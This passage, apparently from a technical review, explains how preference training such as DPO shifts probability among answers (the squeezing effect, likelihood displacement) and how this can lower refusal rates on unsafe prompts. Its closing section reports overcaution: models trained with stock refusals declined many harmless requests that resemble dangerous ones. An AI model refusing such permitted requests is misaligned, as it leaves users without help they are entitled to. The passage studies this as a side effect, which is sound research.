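The main contribution of Liu, Wu and colleagues is a single model that takes the level a as a setting, so developers could make a medical service more cautious than a writing tool. It scored 8.54 on the worst 20 percent in the harmfulness task, compared with 8.58 for a model trained for that level. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) limits the same quantity without changing the model's weights and gives a guarantee that holds for a finite number of test samples.

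### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever one answer loses, others gain. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out which ones gain when a model chooses among fixed options with a softmax. Pushing down option y with a step of size η changes the scores as follows:

change in the score of y = −η × (1 − p_y)

change in the score of any other option i = +η × p_i

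Every other answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of them gains the most. The table shows the effect of a step of size 1 on three answers. Its last column shows the opposite kind of update, which raises B.

| Answer | Before | After pushing C down | After pushing B up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.956 | 0.610 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.043 | 0.373 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.017 |

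Training against C lowers its probability by 0.008, as intended, but it also lowers B's by 0.047, and A's rises by the combined 0.055. Deleting C and rescaling the other probabilities would have left B at 0.091.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for simple models that penalizing an option always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely option. The other options tend to lose probability too, especially when the distribution is already concentrated and the penalized option is already unlikely. Rare harmful outputs in an aligned model meet both conditions. Ordinary reward training seldom penalizes these outputs because it seldom samples them, whereas RePULSe is designed to penalize them and relies on the other half of its loss to keep the most likely output good.

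Language models show signs of the same effect. When Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on answers the model had not written, every answer they tracked lost probability, including the preferred ones. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found this pattern in programming tasks, where the probability moved to whichever output had been most likely before. *SPS* (2026) describes squeezing in reinforcement learning, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that methods for making models forget material lower probabilities in the same way. However, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) warns against predicting a whole training run from a single step, because updates that make good answers more likely can change the outcome along the way.

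### Training for refusals and getting fewer

DPO trains a model to raise the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's. This ratio can rise even when both answers become less likely. If the preferred answer's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the rejected answer's falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the ratio rises from 5 to 100, and the total probability of all other answers rises from 0.4 to 0.899. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement".

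Training a model to prefer one answer over another can shift probability to answers that mean the opposite of the preferred one. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and that of "Yes" rose sharply. They attribute this to the vectors the model uses to score tokens, which reflect meaning. Suppose, in one dimension, that "Yes" sits at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 1.5. An update that favors "No" over "Never" moves the model's internal state by their difference, −0.5. Each token's score changes by its position times that amount. The update therefore lowers the score of "Never" by 0.75 and that of "No" by 0.5, which widens the gap between them as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5.

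The same thing happened when they trained two aligned models to refuse. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench test set, they sampled two answers from the model and preferred a refusal over a non-refusal. If both or neither refused, a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops were similar on prompts held back from training.

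This happened because both answers were refusals for more than 70 percent of the training prompts. If 74.4 percent of Llama's sampled answers were refusals, fewer than 9 percent of its pairs can have contained one refusal and one compliant answer. Hardly any of the training contrasted refusing with complying. Most of it lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of another, which also made refusals in general less likely.

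Razin and colleagues can identify the troublesome pairs in advance. Let h⁺ be the sum of the model's final activations over the tokens of the preferred answer, and h⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Their score is:

similarity score = h⁺ · h⁻ − h⁺ · h⁺

The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A higher score means the two answers are more similar and predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. Adding a term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability also prevented the drop, though it increased refusals less than filtering did.

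### When pushing down is safe

In the three-answer table, pushing C down can lower or raise the harmful mass. If A is a refusal and B and C are harmful, the harmful mass falls from 0.10 to 0.044, partly because squeezing also shrinks B. If A and C are harmful and B is the refusal, it rises from 0.91 to 0.957, because A, the usual answer, becomes more likely even as C nearly disappears.

A developer should therefore check the model's most likely answer first. If that answer is usually harmful, as with the financial misconduct prompts, lowering the probability of rare harmful answers could easily make things worse. Raising the probability of the refusal works much better for these prompts. In the last column of the table, raising B lowers the harmful mass from 0.91 to 0.627, even though C becomes slightly more likely.

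It is not enough for the model's most likely answer to be harmless if the answer being trained against resembles it, as Llama's rejected refusals did. Hajra and colleagues' data avoided this problem by contrasting harmful answers with refusals, the kind of contrast Razin and colleagues found safe.

Paraphrases limit the benefit even when the direction is right. Suppose harmful outputs have a total probability of 0.01, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings. Removing ten of them leaves 0.0099, unless the effect carries over to the rest. Some of it probably does, since close variants of a rejected answer also lost a lot of probability in the programming study. The effect is less likely to reach a harmful answer of a different kind, such as a story that contains the same information as a rejected list, which is a good reason to train on varied examples.

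### The price in harmless requests

None of these studies reports how often its models refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues measure the downside of their training as a drop in average return. Their prompts include ordinary ones, so needless refusals would lower the return if the reward model scored them poorly, but dull or clumsy answers would lower it too. Hajra and colleagues tested only whether the retrained models still gave harmful answers. Razin and colleagues trained their models only to refuse, without trying to keep them helpful, so the higher refusal rates after filtering may include refusals of requests that merely look unsafe.

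Training a model to refuse harmful requests is likely to make it refuse some harmless ones too. Ren and Sutherland show that an update on one input also changes a model's predictions for inputs that it represents similarly. In their example with handwritten digits, training on a 4 raises the probability that the model assigns to "4" for other digits that look like one, such as a 9. A harmless question about blowing up a balloon similarly resembles a request about explosives, and Kim and Kim's model trained with stock refusals answered fewer than half of the harmless requests of that kind.
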